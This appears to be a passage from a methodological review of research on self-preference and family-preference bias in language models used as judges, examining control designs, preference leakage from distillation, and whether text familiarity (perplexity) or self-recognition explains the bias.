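Strong models make few mistakes, so their samples are small. In maths, *N* was 20 for Qwen2.5 72B and 24 for the 32B version, compared with 144 for Llama 3.2 3B. Qwen2.5 7B, with an *N* of 29, had an excess of 9.4 points in maths that narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.051). It is fair to count this among the findings that failed the test, but it isn't evidence that the model has no self-preference. The method also drops any question that only the judge got wrong, since no control exists for it. Self-preference could be strongest on those questions.

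The labels are another weak point. For AlpacaEval, translation and truthfulness, Roytburg and colleagues reused the three "gold" judges from Chen, Wang and colleagues' study. In an appendix, they report a kappa of 0.60 to 0.68 between pairs of these models and 0.77 to 0.84 between each model and the majority. Each model's vote counts toward that majority, so some of the latter agreement is automatic. Agreement between the judges also doesn't show that the labels are right. If the gold judges' biases lead them to mark some of a model's better answers as losers, the model's justified votes for those answers will look like self-preference. Subtracting the controls wouldn't fix this unless the labels were equally unfair to the controls.

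Two answers can also both lose to the same rival without being equally bad. An answer of $115 for Benjamin's books is a worse error than $295, and a judge that prefers $295 may be responding to that difference. The problem is more serious for summaries, which can be slightly or much worse than the rival's. GPT-4's controls for news summaries came from three newer models, Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B. If their losing summaries were better than GPT-4's, GPT-4 was right to give them more votes, and its excess of −17.8 is weak evidence of bias against itself. GPT-5.2, another OpenAI model, provided the labels. If it was lenient toward GPT-4, only GPT-4's clearly poor summaries would have counted as losses, which would push the excess down further.

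Roytburg and colleagues checked the matching in several ways. Judges with high overall win rates tended to have controls from models with high win rates, with a correlation of 0.85. This makes a large average gap in ability unlikely but can't show that two particular answers were equally bad. They also tried two stricter ways of choosing controls. One kept only controls with the same wrong final answer as the judge's, and the other used only the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy. The table gives the average excess, in points, across maths, code and MMLU for the three judges with the largest values, with standard errors in brackets.

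| Judge | All controls | Same wrong answer | Two closest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.4 (1.8) | 13.5 (2.3) | 2.1 (3.2) |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 11.6 (1.7) | 11.8 (2.4) | 3.9 (3.9) |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 12.8 (1.7) | 7.9 (2.5) | 7.9 (3.8) |

The middle column helps show whether a judge is merely repeating its own misunderstanding. If it were, it should have rated another model's answer with the same mistake just as highly. These three judges still preferred their own version by 8 to 14 points, so something in the working or the wording must have mattered too. The other eight judges showed no such preference in this comparison.

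With the two closest models as controls, only Qwen2.5 72B has an excess of about twice its standard error. Four of the eleven models change sign under one strategy or the other, although the researchers count only two and describe the three strategies as consistent. The appendix is also hard to reconcile with the main results. It gives Gemma 2 27B an average of −6.8 points with all controls, but the main table shows a positive excess for it on all three tests, including 8.4 points on code.

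Controls from the judge's own family could hide self-preference. If Qwen2.5 72B favors answers from all Qwen models, it will vote for a Qwen control almost as often as for its own answer, and the subtraction will remove most of the preference. The main analysis allows such controls. When Roytburg and colleagues left them out, the average difference in votes rose only from about 2.0 points to 2.3, and the overall trends stayed the same. But that average covers all the judges and could conceal a larger change for a few of them.

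The researchers also measured *entropy*, which is highest when a judge is evenly split between two answers and zero when it is certain. Judges that were uncertain about their own wrong answers tended to be similarly uncertain about the controls, with a correlation of 0.85. Roytburg and colleagues take this as evidence that uncertainty drives the votes. But entropy doesn't depend on which answer the judge prefers. A judge that votes for its own answer with probability 0.9 and for the control with probability 0.1 has an entropy of 0.47 bits in both cases, despite its large self-preference.

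### Other ways to control for quality

Studies of newer judges have used different controls and disagree on how common self-preference is. Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference close to zero after adjustment. Before adjustment, GPT-5.5 scored its own ingredient sets 0.86 points above the others, while the small Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored its own 0.90 points below. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers of equal quality. Eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured the other answer and three were close to neutral. DeepSeek-V3.2 was among the most self-favouring models and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least.

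In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), by contrast, all eight judges favoured their own answers when ranking answers to medical questions. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the rest of the panel did. This design compares different judges' rankings of the same answer, whereas Roytburg and colleagues compare one judge's assessments of different answers. Comparison with the panel controls for how good the answer looks to other models, but not for a judge's tendency to favour a particular treatment, which could lead it both to recommend that treatment and to rank every answer recommending it highly. Including another model's answer with the same recommendation as a control could separate this tendency from self-preference.

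Self-preference also looks different depending on whether it is measured by scores or rankings. One of the eight judges, Terra, scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than other judges did, yet ranked them above 93.7% of the competing answers. A judge that scores all answers strictly can give its own a low score and still rank it first.

### Why rubric grading gave much larger ratios

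An average excess of a few points and the ratio of 20 that Pombal and colleagues reported for GPT-5 seem hard to reconcile partly because they are in different units. The table puts the results on the same scale. For rubric grading, its columns show how often the judge marked failed criteria as passed in its own answers and in those of unrelated models.

| Judge and test | Format | Own | Others | Difference (points) | Ratio |
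|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | Pairwise | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 | 1.55 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, code | Pairwise | 25.8% | 15.5% | 10.3 | 1.66 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, LiveCodeBench | Rubric | 77.8% | 57.9% | 19.9 | 1.34 |
| GPT-5, HealthBench | Rubric | 8.3% | 5.4% | 2.9 | 1.54 |
| GPT-5, LiveCodeBench | Rubric | 38.0% | 1.9% | 36.1 | 20.15 |

Most of the rubric ratios are similar to those for the stronger pairwise judges. Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU and GPT-5 on HealthBench have almost the same ratio, even though Llama's difference is eight times GPT-5's. A pairwise judge that is unsure will choose a wrong answer about half the time, which limits how large its ratio can be. With a control rate of 42.1%, Llama's ratio couldn't have exceeded 2.4.

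GPT-5's result on LiveCodeBench is still exceptional when measured in points. The rubric study's lack of matching doesn't seem to explain it, because Pombal and colleagues also compared GPT-5 with one model at a time on tests that both had failed. GPT-5 was 5.5 times as likely to pass its own failed answer as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, 7.1 times as likely as GPT-oss-120B's and 12.3 times as likely as Qwen 3 235B's. Each ratio is based on 209 to 247 tests and has a wide interval, but the lowest bound is 3.1. On HealthBench, the same restriction gave ratios of 1.3 to 1.5. GPT-5 may still have been repeating its own misreading of the problem. Roytburg and colleagues' controls with the same wrong answer come closer to ruling that out.

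The grading format is an unlikely explanation, since Pombal and colleagues found more self-preference in pairwise comparison than in rubric grading. The choice of models is a more likely one, because GPT-5 is much stronger than any judge in Roytburg and colleagues' study, where the larger excesses also tended to belong to stronger models. Llama 4 Scout, the only judge in both studies, had similar ratios in each: 1.23 in pairwise comparison on reading questions, and 1.05 and 1.17 in rubric grading on IFEval and LiveCodeBench. But results from one modestly capable judge on different tasks don't show whether GPT-5 would behave the same way in both formats. Testing that would require giving GPT-5 pairs of programs in which the losing program contains the same error whether GPT-5 or another model wrote it.

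## Whether judges favour their own model family

Companies release models in families, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini or the small and large versions of Llama, and the members often share training data and methods. If judges favour models from their own family, keeping a model from grading its own answers won't make its grades neutral, because it may still grade answers from related models.

Roytburg and colleagues' average result changed little when they left out controls from the judge's own family, but they had designed their study to measure self-preference rather than family preference.

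### Every judge grades every family

A *crossed design* measures family preference more directly. Every judge grades the same answers from every family, including its own, so researchers can compare the grades a judge gives its own family's answers with the grades other judges give them.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Judges Matters*, using four families of open-weight models from 2024, which anyone can download: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. For the main comparison, each family supplied one judge and one candidate, and no judge graded its own output. Each judge compared all six pairs of candidates, in both orders, on 194 open-ended prompts from existing chatbot benchmarks, for a total of 9,312 judgments (194 × 6 × 2 × 4). The researchers excluded a fifth family, Falcon, under rules set in advance, because its judge declared a tie 88.5% of the time.

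An answer scores 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, averaged over the two orders. If a judge picks a different winner in each order, both answers score 0.5. A judge's *support* for a family is the average score it gives that family over all the family's contests. The two answers in a contest split one point, and each family is in half of the contests, so a judge's support for the four families always adds up to 2.

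### Comparing judges on the same answers

The gap between a judge's support for its own family and its average support for the others reflects answer quality as well as any bias. The Qwen judge gives Qwen 0.620 and the other three families 0.460 on average, a gap of 0.160. The Yi judge's gap is −0.004. Qwen had the strongest answers in this set and Yi the weakest, so a fair judge would also have given Qwen more.

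Awuni and colleagues instead compare the four judges' support for the same family. A family's *lift* is the support it gets from its own judge minus the average support it gets from the other three. The other judges give Qwen 0.544 on average, and its lift is 0.076. Yi gets less support from the other judges, 0.421 on average, but its own judge gives it 0.497, so its lift is also 0.076.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Own judge's average for the others | Apparent bias | Other judges' average for this family | Lift (95% interval) |
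|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.160 | 0.544 | 0.076 (0.050–0.102) |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.486 | 0.056 | 0.509 | 0.034 (0.007–0.060) |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.486 | 0.057 | 0.459 | 0.084 (0.056–0.111) |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | −0.004 | 0.421 | 0.076 (0.050–0.103) |

A little algebra shows what the second comparison removes. Write the support that judge *j* gives family *c* as

*P*(*j*, *c*) = 0.5 + *b*(*c*) + *g*(*j*, *c*)

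Here *b* is how far the family's average support from all four judges lies above or below 0.5, which stands for the quality of its answers. The last term, *g*, is whatever this particular judge adds or takes away. The *b* values sum to zero over the families, and the *g* values sum to zero along every row and column. For a family *f*, the two comparisons then come to

apparent bias = (4/3) × [*b*(*f*) + *g*(*f*, *f*)]

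lift = (4/3) × *g*(*f*, *f*)

The four judges give Qwen an average of 0.563, so *b* is 0.063. Answer quality accounts for 4/3 × 0.063 = 0.084 of Qwen's apparent bias of 0.160, leaving 0.076. For Yi, *b* is −0.060, so its weaker answers had hidden a lift of the same size.

Across all four families, the average lift is 6.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 8.4. The correction changes which judges look biased, but the apparent biases have the same average because the families' strengths cancel out.

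The lift also slightly overstates how much a judge favours its own family, because the other judges favour theirs. Suppose every judge adds 5 points to its own family in each contest. When the Gemma judge compares Qwen with Gemma, Qwen loses 5 points. That is one of Qwen's three contests before that judge, so Qwen's average there falls by about 1.7 points. Qwen's own judge scores it 5 points too high and the others score it about 1.7 points too low, which makes a lift of about 6.7. The observed average lift therefore corresponds to about 5 points of extra support in each contest.

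### A poor judge can look loyal

Comparing judges on the same answers removes differences between the candidates, but the judges also differ in ability. A judge that chose at random would give every family about 0.5. If the Yi judge chose at random, its lift for Yi would be about 0.5 − 0.421 = 0.079, almost exactly what Awuni and colleagues found. The Yi judge may therefore have favoured Yi, or it may have failed to detect that Yi's answers were worse. Its results for the other three families would help to separate these explanations, since random choices would give each of them about 0.5 too.

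A good judge from a strong family can look more biased than it is. The Qwen judge changed its verdicts with the order of the answers less often than the other judges did, and it may have favoured Qwen's answers partly because it was better at recognising that they were good. Removing the Qwen judge lowers the overall lift from 6.7 points to 3.7, while removing any one of the other judges raises it to between 7.1 and 9.1.

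Gemma is the clearest case of family preference. The Gemma judge gave Gemma a score of 0.543, while the other judges gave it 0.459. The Gemma judge reversed its verdict in 78.8% of pairs when the order of the answers changed, and each reversal counts as 0.5. This unreliability would pull its score for Gemma from 0.459 toward 0.5, but not above it. If the reversal rate was similar in the contests involving Gemma, the judge must have chosen its own family in about 70% of the contests where its verdict stayed the same.

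The researchers also had the smaller model from each family judge the same answers on a third of the prompts, at full numerical precision. The overall lift was 6.6 points, and all four estimates were positive, although those for Qwen and Llama could be zero. If the smaller models had written the answers, this run would measure self-preference and not just family preference.

### Human labels

To check for differences in quality that the panel had missed, Awuni and colleagues had three people with graduate training in language processing label 400 pairs without knowing which models had written the answers. They excluded one annotator under rules set in advance. The other two agreed only modestly, on 266 pairs (kappa = 0.482).

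Awuni and colleagues estimated how much a shared family raised a candidate's odds of support, using the 248 of these pairs that all four judges had also graded. The coefficient was 0.370 without the human label and 0.382 with it. Both mean the odds were about 45% higher when the judge and the candidate were related. The researchers take the similarity of the two estimates as evidence that quality doesn't explain the effect.

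The check against human labels adds less than it seems to. In the crossed design, all four judges graded the same pairs, so the human labels were the same for every judge and can't explain an average difference between them. The labels would be more useful for pairs on which the related judge and the others disagree. The related judge's extra votes would be errors if people mostly sided with the others, but if people sided with the related judge, its votes may reflect something good in the answer.

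### Order reversals and the choice of panel

Across the panel of judges, 55.4% of pairs got a different winner when the order of the answers changed. The rate was 42.1% for the Qwen judge, 47.3% for Llama, 53.4% for Yi and 78.8% for Gemma.

Ordinary inconsistency can't make the winner change more than 50% of the time when the answers are swapped. If a judge picks one answer with probability *p* in either order, the winner changes with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 0.5. If the judge instead ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability *q*, the winner changes with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². Gemma's rate fits a *q* of about 0.88.

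Averaging over both orders stops position bias from creating a false lift, but it also hides real preference, because every pair whose verdict changes with the order counts as a draw. Among the pairs with consistent verdicts, the overall lift was 21.1 points. Awuni and colleagues don't treat this as a better estimate, since the consistent pairs come disproportionately from some judges and may differ in other ways.

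They also tested how much the choice of judges affects the result of a contest. Their standard panel had one judge from each family. When they used panels in which one judge shared a family with one of the candidates, 18.5% of the outcomes changed (interval 16.4% to 20.8%). Family preference can't explain all of these changes, because a panel with different members also has different position bias and makes different mistakes. Just removing one family from the standard panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of the outcomes. An all-Gemma panel differed from the standard panel in 58.3% of outcomes, mostly because so many of its verdicts depended on the order of the answers.

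### Human scores as the measure of quality

Direct scoring needs a different method because the judge's marks have no fixed total. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used regression. Nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 questions and summarisation tasks, then scored all 5,364 answers on up to six qualities, such as completeness and factual correctness. Three trained annotators also scored every answer.

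Leaving out a term for the quality being scored, the regression is

judge's score = *a* + *d* + *b* × human score + *s* + *f*

In this formula, *a* is a general starting level and *d* is the judge's leniency. The slope *b* is how closely the judge follows the human scores. The term *s* applies only when the judge wrote the answer, and *f* only when another member of its family did. With illustrative values of *b* = 0.8 and *s* = 0.25, and with *a* and *d* at zero, an answer that people score at 0.5 gets 0.40 if an unrelated model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge did.

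GPT and Claude judges gave other members of their families higher scores than expected from the human scores, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also favoured their own answers, while Llama 3 8B scored its own lower than expected, especially for faithfulness to the source text. These effects are small in absolute terms, but most average scores were between 0.90 and 1.0, and self-preference was about as large as the 0.02 gap that could separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-4o.

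The result depends on how well the human scores capture quality. Agreement between the annotators was low, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28, partly because nearly all the marks were high, which depresses the statistic. All three annotators gave the same mark 81% of the time. Still, if the human scores miss real differences in quality, those differences will show up in the regression as favouritism. Strong families would then seem to favour themselves and weak models would seem self-critical, which is roughly the pattern Spiliopoulou and colleagues found.

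Two of their results make this less likely to be the full explanation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also raised the scores of Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet, which are older and weaker models. And the family preference of GPT and Claude judges remained when the researchers replaced the human scores with scores from models in another family, adjusted for length, or removed the answers of the two weakest models.

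Awuni and colleagues did find a lift for Llama, but it was the smallest they found, and the lower end of its interval was 0.7 points. They also used a later version of Llama and pairwise comparison, the format in which Pombal and colleagues had found the most self-preference. A slight preference can decide a comparison between two similar answers but be too small to change either answer's score by a whole point on a five-point scale.

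### Checks in studies of other things

Some researchers check for family preference because they rely on a model as the judge in a study of something else. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* by Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025), models read academic papers and drew diagrams of cause and effect. The judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, compared each diagram with the paper and the correct diagram. One of the candidates, DeepSeek-R1, was from the judge's own family, so the researchers also had Gemini 3 Flash score some of the same diagrams.

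On a scale from 0 to 1, the two judges' scores differed by 0.128 for 292 diagrams by DeepSeek-R1, 0.114 for 214 by Llama 3.1 8B and 0.122 for 89 by QwQ 32B. If the DeepSeek judge favoured DeepSeek-R1, the gap for that model should be clearly different from the other two, but it is only 0.014 larger than Llama's and 0.006 larger than QwQ's. The paper is also inconsistent about which judge was more lenient, so it is unclear whether even this small difference favours DeepSeek-R1.

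Saklad and colleagues had enough data to detect a lift of a few points. The difference between the two judges' scores had a standard deviation of 0.09, so with 595 diagrams the comparison between DeepSeek's diagrams and the other models' is accurate to within about 1.5 points. In a separate check, four judges scored the same 41 diagrams. DeepSeek-R1 produced all 41, so this check can show whether the judges agree but not whether DeepSeek treats its relative differently.

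Newer judges also could have shown only limited favouritism in a test of automated peer review. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted errors in scientific papers and asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash whether each review had found them. Many of the reviews came from models in the same three families. A judge that wrongly credited a review from its own family would often have disagreed with the other two, but all three agreed in 93.5% of 4,084 cases. The remaining 6.5% includes disagreements of every kind, not just those that favouritism could explain.

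In both studies the judges had the required contents of a correct answer, which left less room for subjective judgement. In *Re-Search* (2026), a study of how models develop research ideas through a questioning game, three judges scored the models that asked the questions. Each judge scored its own family 0.17 to 0.33 points higher than the other two judges did. General leniency can't explain all three results, because each judge can't be more lenient than the other two. However, two of the judges, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, were scoring themselves, so much of this is self-preference rather than preference for other models in the family. It also had little effect on the ranking, since every judge ranked GPT-5.4 first and the Qwen judge ranked its own model last.

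In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent judges from favouring their own model family through the scoring rule. Four models had to explain what 163 components of small neural networks do. Two of them, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, marked the explanations, and the lower mark counted. A judge therefore can't raise its own model's final mark above the other judge's mark.

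The rule may still favour those two models. If each marks its own explanations generously, they have to satisfy only one strict judge, while Claude's have to satisfy two. Gemini finished with 0.59 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 0.58, so a slight advantage could have decided the order. The sample is too small to show whether it did. If the two judges' marks for an explanation typically differed by 0.3, the average over 163 components would be uncertain by about 5 points in either direction, which is as large as the preference Awuni and colleagues measured.

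### Models trained on the judge's answers

A candidate can also resemble a judge from another company. Developers often train a new model, the *student*, on answers written by a stronger one, the *teacher*, and the student may pick up the teacher's style along with its knowledge. If the teacher or a related model later acts as the judge, it may score the student's answers too highly. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named and measured this effect in *Preference Leakage*.

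The researchers had three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, and did the same with Qwen2.5 14B. They started from versions without instruction tuning so that these student models would not have already learned from another chatbot. Students built on the same base model then competed in pairs on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, with their teachers as judges.

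In one of these contests, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student a win rate of 55.1% against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave the same student 36.8%. Both judges saw the same answers, so the 18.3-point gap can't come from a difference in answer quality.

Li and colleagues convert such gaps into a *preference leakage score*. For each student, they calculate the percentage by which the win rate from its own teacher exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates. GPT-4o's student averages 45.95%, and its own teacher's figure is 9.15 points higher, an excess of 19.9%. Gemini's student has win rates of 63.2% from Gemini and 44.9% from GPT-4o, which average 54.05% and give an excess of 16.9%. The score is the mean of the two excesses, 18.4%.

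The score is a relative change, but when the students are closely matched it is close to the gap between the judges in percentage points. It doesn't show how much of the gap comes from each judge, because one neutral judge and one very partial judge could produce the same score as two moderately partial ones. The table gives the average score over the two benchmarks.

| The two judges, each with its own student | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
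|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −3.5% | 0.9% |

Four of the six pairs of judges show clear leakage with both base models. The near-zero scores for GPT-4o and Llama could mean that neither favours its student, or that the two judges like similar prose, so each favours both students and the subtraction cancels the preference. Three annotators also compared 100 pairs of answers for each contest. By this comparison, Gemini was the most partial to its students and Llama the least.

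Li and colleagues varied the relationship between teacher and judge to see how the effect depends on it. They did this for the comparison between two Mistral 7B students, one taught by GPT-4o and the other by Gemini.

| Who wrote the training answers | Average score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| An earlier student of the judge, on the prompts it had trained on | 19.3% |
| An earlier student of the judge, on new prompts | 22.3% |
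| A close relative of the judge | 8.9% |
| A more distant relative of the judge | 2.8% |

In the second and third rows, the judge's preferences passed through two rounds of training with little loss. For the close relatives, the judges were GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their score of 8.9% means a gap of roughly 9 points between two judges with opposite preferences. In Awuni and colleagues' panel, a judge gave its own family about 5 extra points in each contest, so two judges from the competing families would differ by about 10. The two gaps are similar in size, although the studies used different models and different kinds of relationship. For the distant relatives, the judges were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Both are weaker models, and if their verdicts were also noisier, the noise would have lowered the score even if their preference for the related answers was just as strong.

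The score also depended on the training method. It was 23.6% for students that learned to imitate their teacher's answers, 5.2% for students that learned from the teacher's choices between two answers, and −2.7% for students that had no extra training and just saw four of the teacher's answers as examples in the prompt. Mixing in other training data reduced leakage in proportion, with no threshold below which it disappeared. Leakage was lowest on mathematical questions and higher on writing and programming.

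There is much less evidence from real leaderboards. AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a GPT-4 judge, ranks three Vicuna models trained on answers from GPT models an average of 1.33 places higher than LMArena does, which uses human votes. The comparison covers only three models, and Li and colleagues don't show how much the rankings of similar models not trained on GPT answers differ between the two leaderboards.

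Preference leakage also makes it harder to tell which judges are unrelated to a candidate, because developers rarely disclose which models' answers they trained on. This affects the crossed design too. If Yi had been trained on text from Qwen models, for example, the Qwen judge might favour Yi's answers. The measured lift for Yi would then be too small, because one of the judges counted as unrelated was also favouring it.

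## Tests of why judges favour familiar text

Awuni and colleagues found that judges favoured answers from their own model families without being told which model had written each answer, so something in the text must have caused the preference. A judge may favour text that it can easily predict, which usually includes its own answers and those from its family. Alternatively, it may recognise its own writing and favour it for that reason.

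### Measuring how familiar a text is

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Researchers can therefore feed it a finished text and check how probable it found each token. Perplexity combines these probabilities into one number. For a text of *n* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n*)

Here *p*₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token, and so on. A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave every token a probability of 1. A perplexity of 5 means that its predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among five equally likely tokens.

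"The total is $280" and "Benjamin's outlay equals $280" both correctly state the price of Benjamin's books. If each word is one token, a judge might assign the words in the first answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5, for a perplexity of 1.6, and those in the second 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, for a perplexity of 5.6. The higher perplexity means that the second wording is much less familiar to the judge.

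Conventional prose tends to have low perplexity for every model. A model's own answers usually have especially low perplexity for that model, because it generated them by choosing words to which it assigned high probability. A judge that rewarded low perplexity would therefore show both fluency bias and self-preference, even if it could not identify its own answers.

Low perplexity can also be a sign of quality, because a model that has learned a subject will assign a higher probability to a correct statement than to a false one. A test of the hypothesis therefore has to show that judges score familiar text higher than its quality warrants.

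### Comparing judges with human voters

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) proposed this explanation in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* after measuring self-preference against human visitors' votes on 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations. The judges were eight of the models in those conversations, all from 2023 or earlier.

For pairs that include one of the judge's own answers, the bias measure is the judge's rate of agreement with voters who preferred its answer, minus its rate of agreement with voters who preferred the other answer. GPT-4 agreed with 1,852 of the 1,960 voters who preferred its answer (0.945), but with only 118 of the 278 who preferred the other one (0.425). Its bias was 0.520, the highest of the eight models. Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B also favoured their own answers, and three models had negative scores.

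A judge that flips a coin scores zero on this measure, an advantage over measures that make random voting look like self-preference. But voters' mistakes can produce a high score even when the judge makes none. Suppose a strong model's answer is better in 900 of 1,000 pairs, the model judges every pair correctly, and voters choose the worse answer 10% of the time. Voters will prefer the other model's answer in 180 pairs and be wrong in 90 of them. The judge therefore agrees with 50% of the votes for the other model's answer and 98.8% of the votes for its own. The difference between these rates gives a measured bias of 0.49. For a weak model that loses 900 of the 1,000 pairs, the same voter error rate produces a bias of −0.49.

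This effect could explain much of GPT-4's score, since voters preferred its answer in 88% of its pairs. It can't explain all the scores, though, because GPT-3.5 scored close to zero despite being a stronger model than Vicuna-13B or Koala-13B.

To test the role of familiarity, Wataoka and colleagues calculated each judge's perplexity for both answers in every pair. They grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity and compared how often the judge and the voters chose a given answer in each group. Of the six judges for which they could get perplexities, four favoured the more familiar answer more strongly than the voters did. Newer Llama 2 and Llama 3 models did the same when they judged the old answers.

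Wataoka and colleagues then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that did not. For the same four judges, the two sets gave similar results at each level of perplexity. They infer from this that the judges' preference depends on familiarity rather than authorship.

This is the best evidence in the paper for the familiarity hypothesis, but it leaves out GPT-4, the judge with the largest measured bias, because OpenAI doesn't provide the probabilities needed to calculate its perplexity. Of the four judges analysed, only Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B had shown much self-preference. A third, oasst-pythia-12B, strongly preferred familiar text but had a negative bias score. If familiarity were the main cause of self-preference, that model should have overrated its own answers. Its negative score may be another result of voter error, in which case the bias measure doesn't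 reliably identify which judges favour their own answers.

A judge can favour familiar (low-perplexity) answers more strongly than the voters do without being biased. If those answers are better on average, a judge that makes fewer mistakes than the voters will choose them more often. Vicuna-7B is probably too weak to make fewer mistakes than the voters, but this could partly explain Llama 3's results.

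### Adjusting for familiarity

Awuni and colleagues recorded the probability each judge assigned to the first 400 characters of every answer. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for answers from other families. These correspond to perplexities of about 2 and 4, so the judges predicted answers from their own families much better.

The researchers then added this information to a regression that already adjusted for answer quality, style and length. The coefficient for a shared family fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, which means that a related candidate's advantage in odds fell from about 35% to 12%. Familiarity predicted the judges' support almost equally well whether or not the candidate was related to the judge, which is what we would expect if judges reward familiar text from any author.

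Awuni and colleagues warn against concluding that familiarity causes 61% of family preference. Part of the problem is statistical. In this kind of regression, adding a variable that helps to predict the verdict also changes the scale of the other coefficients, so the drop from one regression model to the next doesn't measure the share of family preference that familiarity explains.

A more serious problem is that the same training could make an answer both familiar and highly rated. Suppose the developers of one family trained all its models to end a calculation by checking the result. A judge from that family would assign the check a high probability, which would lower the answer's perplexity. The judge might also rate the answer higher because its training had rewarded checks. Adjusting for perplexity would then shrink the family coefficient even if the judge's verdicts did not depend on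 how predictable the text was.

The remaining coefficient of 0.116 isn't proof of a second cause, because the first 400 characters are a rough measure of how familiar a long answer is. A better measure might have reduced the coefficient further.

For each of the nine open-weight judges, Pombal and colleagues sorted all twelve models' outputs by perplexity and recalculated the self-preference ratio within each quarter of the ranking. If familiarity explains self-preference, the ratio should be close to 1 when a judge's own outputs are compared with equally familiar outputs from other models.

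| Benchmark | Ratio in the most familiar quarter | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.94 | 0.89–1.03 |
| HealthBench | 1.03 | 1.01–1.06 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1.48 | 1.10–2.61 |

The ratio is close to 1 on two of the benchmarks, but on LiveCodeBench the judges passed their own failed programs about one and a half times as often. The ratios for the other quarters are imprecise because few of the judges' own outputs fall into them. In one, the LiveCodeBench ratio is 17.63 with an interval from 0 to 44.

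Even the 1.48 doesn't rule out familiarity as the explanation. A quarter of twelve models' outputs is a wide group, and the judge's own programs can make up at most about a third of it. They may well be the most familiar programs in the group, so the comparison is only roughly matched for familiarity. A judge could also have passed its own programs because it misread the problem in the same way when writing them and when grading them, and sorting by perplexity doesn't address this.

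Length may also have been a factor. With all twelve judges included, the LiveCodeBench ratio was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own programs and 5.32 for the longest. Pombal and colleagues suggest that longer outputs are harder to evaluate. On IFEval, the ratio did not rise with length.

### Preference for answers in English

If judges mostly reward text they find easy to predict, they should also prefer answers in languages they know well. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, tested this with multiple-choice questions professionally translated into 14 languages. The judge saw a right and a wrong answer, one in English and the other in another language, and was told to ignore the language.

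The researchers compared a judge's accuracy when the right answer was in English with its accuracy when the right answer was in the other language. On English questions, most of the seven judges, which included GPT-5.1, were more accurate when the right answer was also in English, so they were choosing English answers partly because of the language. On questions in the other language, the results varied. Aya Expanse 32B still almost always preferred English answers, while M-Prometheus-14B, a model trained to judge in many languages, almost always preferred answers in the language of the question.

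Differences in perplexity explained only roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in the judge's preference, based on a correlation of about −0.3 to −0.4. For a given difference in perplexity, M-Prometheus was more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one.

Zhou and colleagues then fitted two regressions, one with perplexity alone and one that also included the languages of the two answers. Adding the languages improved the predictions most for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba, and much less for Chinese. They conclude that preference for a language isn't just a preference for low perplexity.

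The result is convincing within limits, but perplexity is hard to compare across languages. Models often split a word in a less common language into many short tokens, and the later tokens may be easy to predict from the first few. The average perplexity per token can then understate how unfamiliar the text is. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 rewrite each answer in the judge's usual phrasing before measuring its perplexity, and there were too many rewrites to check by hand. They acknowledge that errors in the rewrites could make perplexity look less important than it is.

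Some judges could barely understand the Yoruba answers. When both answers were in Yoruba, or both in Swahili, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B scored close to chance. A judge that chooses English because it can't understand the other answer has a different problem from one that understands both and favours the more familiar wording.

### Recognising its own writing

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) proposed that judges favour their own answers because they recognise them. They asked models to pick out their own news summaries from those written by other models and people, and separately asked which summaries they preferred. GPT-4 and Llama 2 recognised their own summaries more often than chance without special training.

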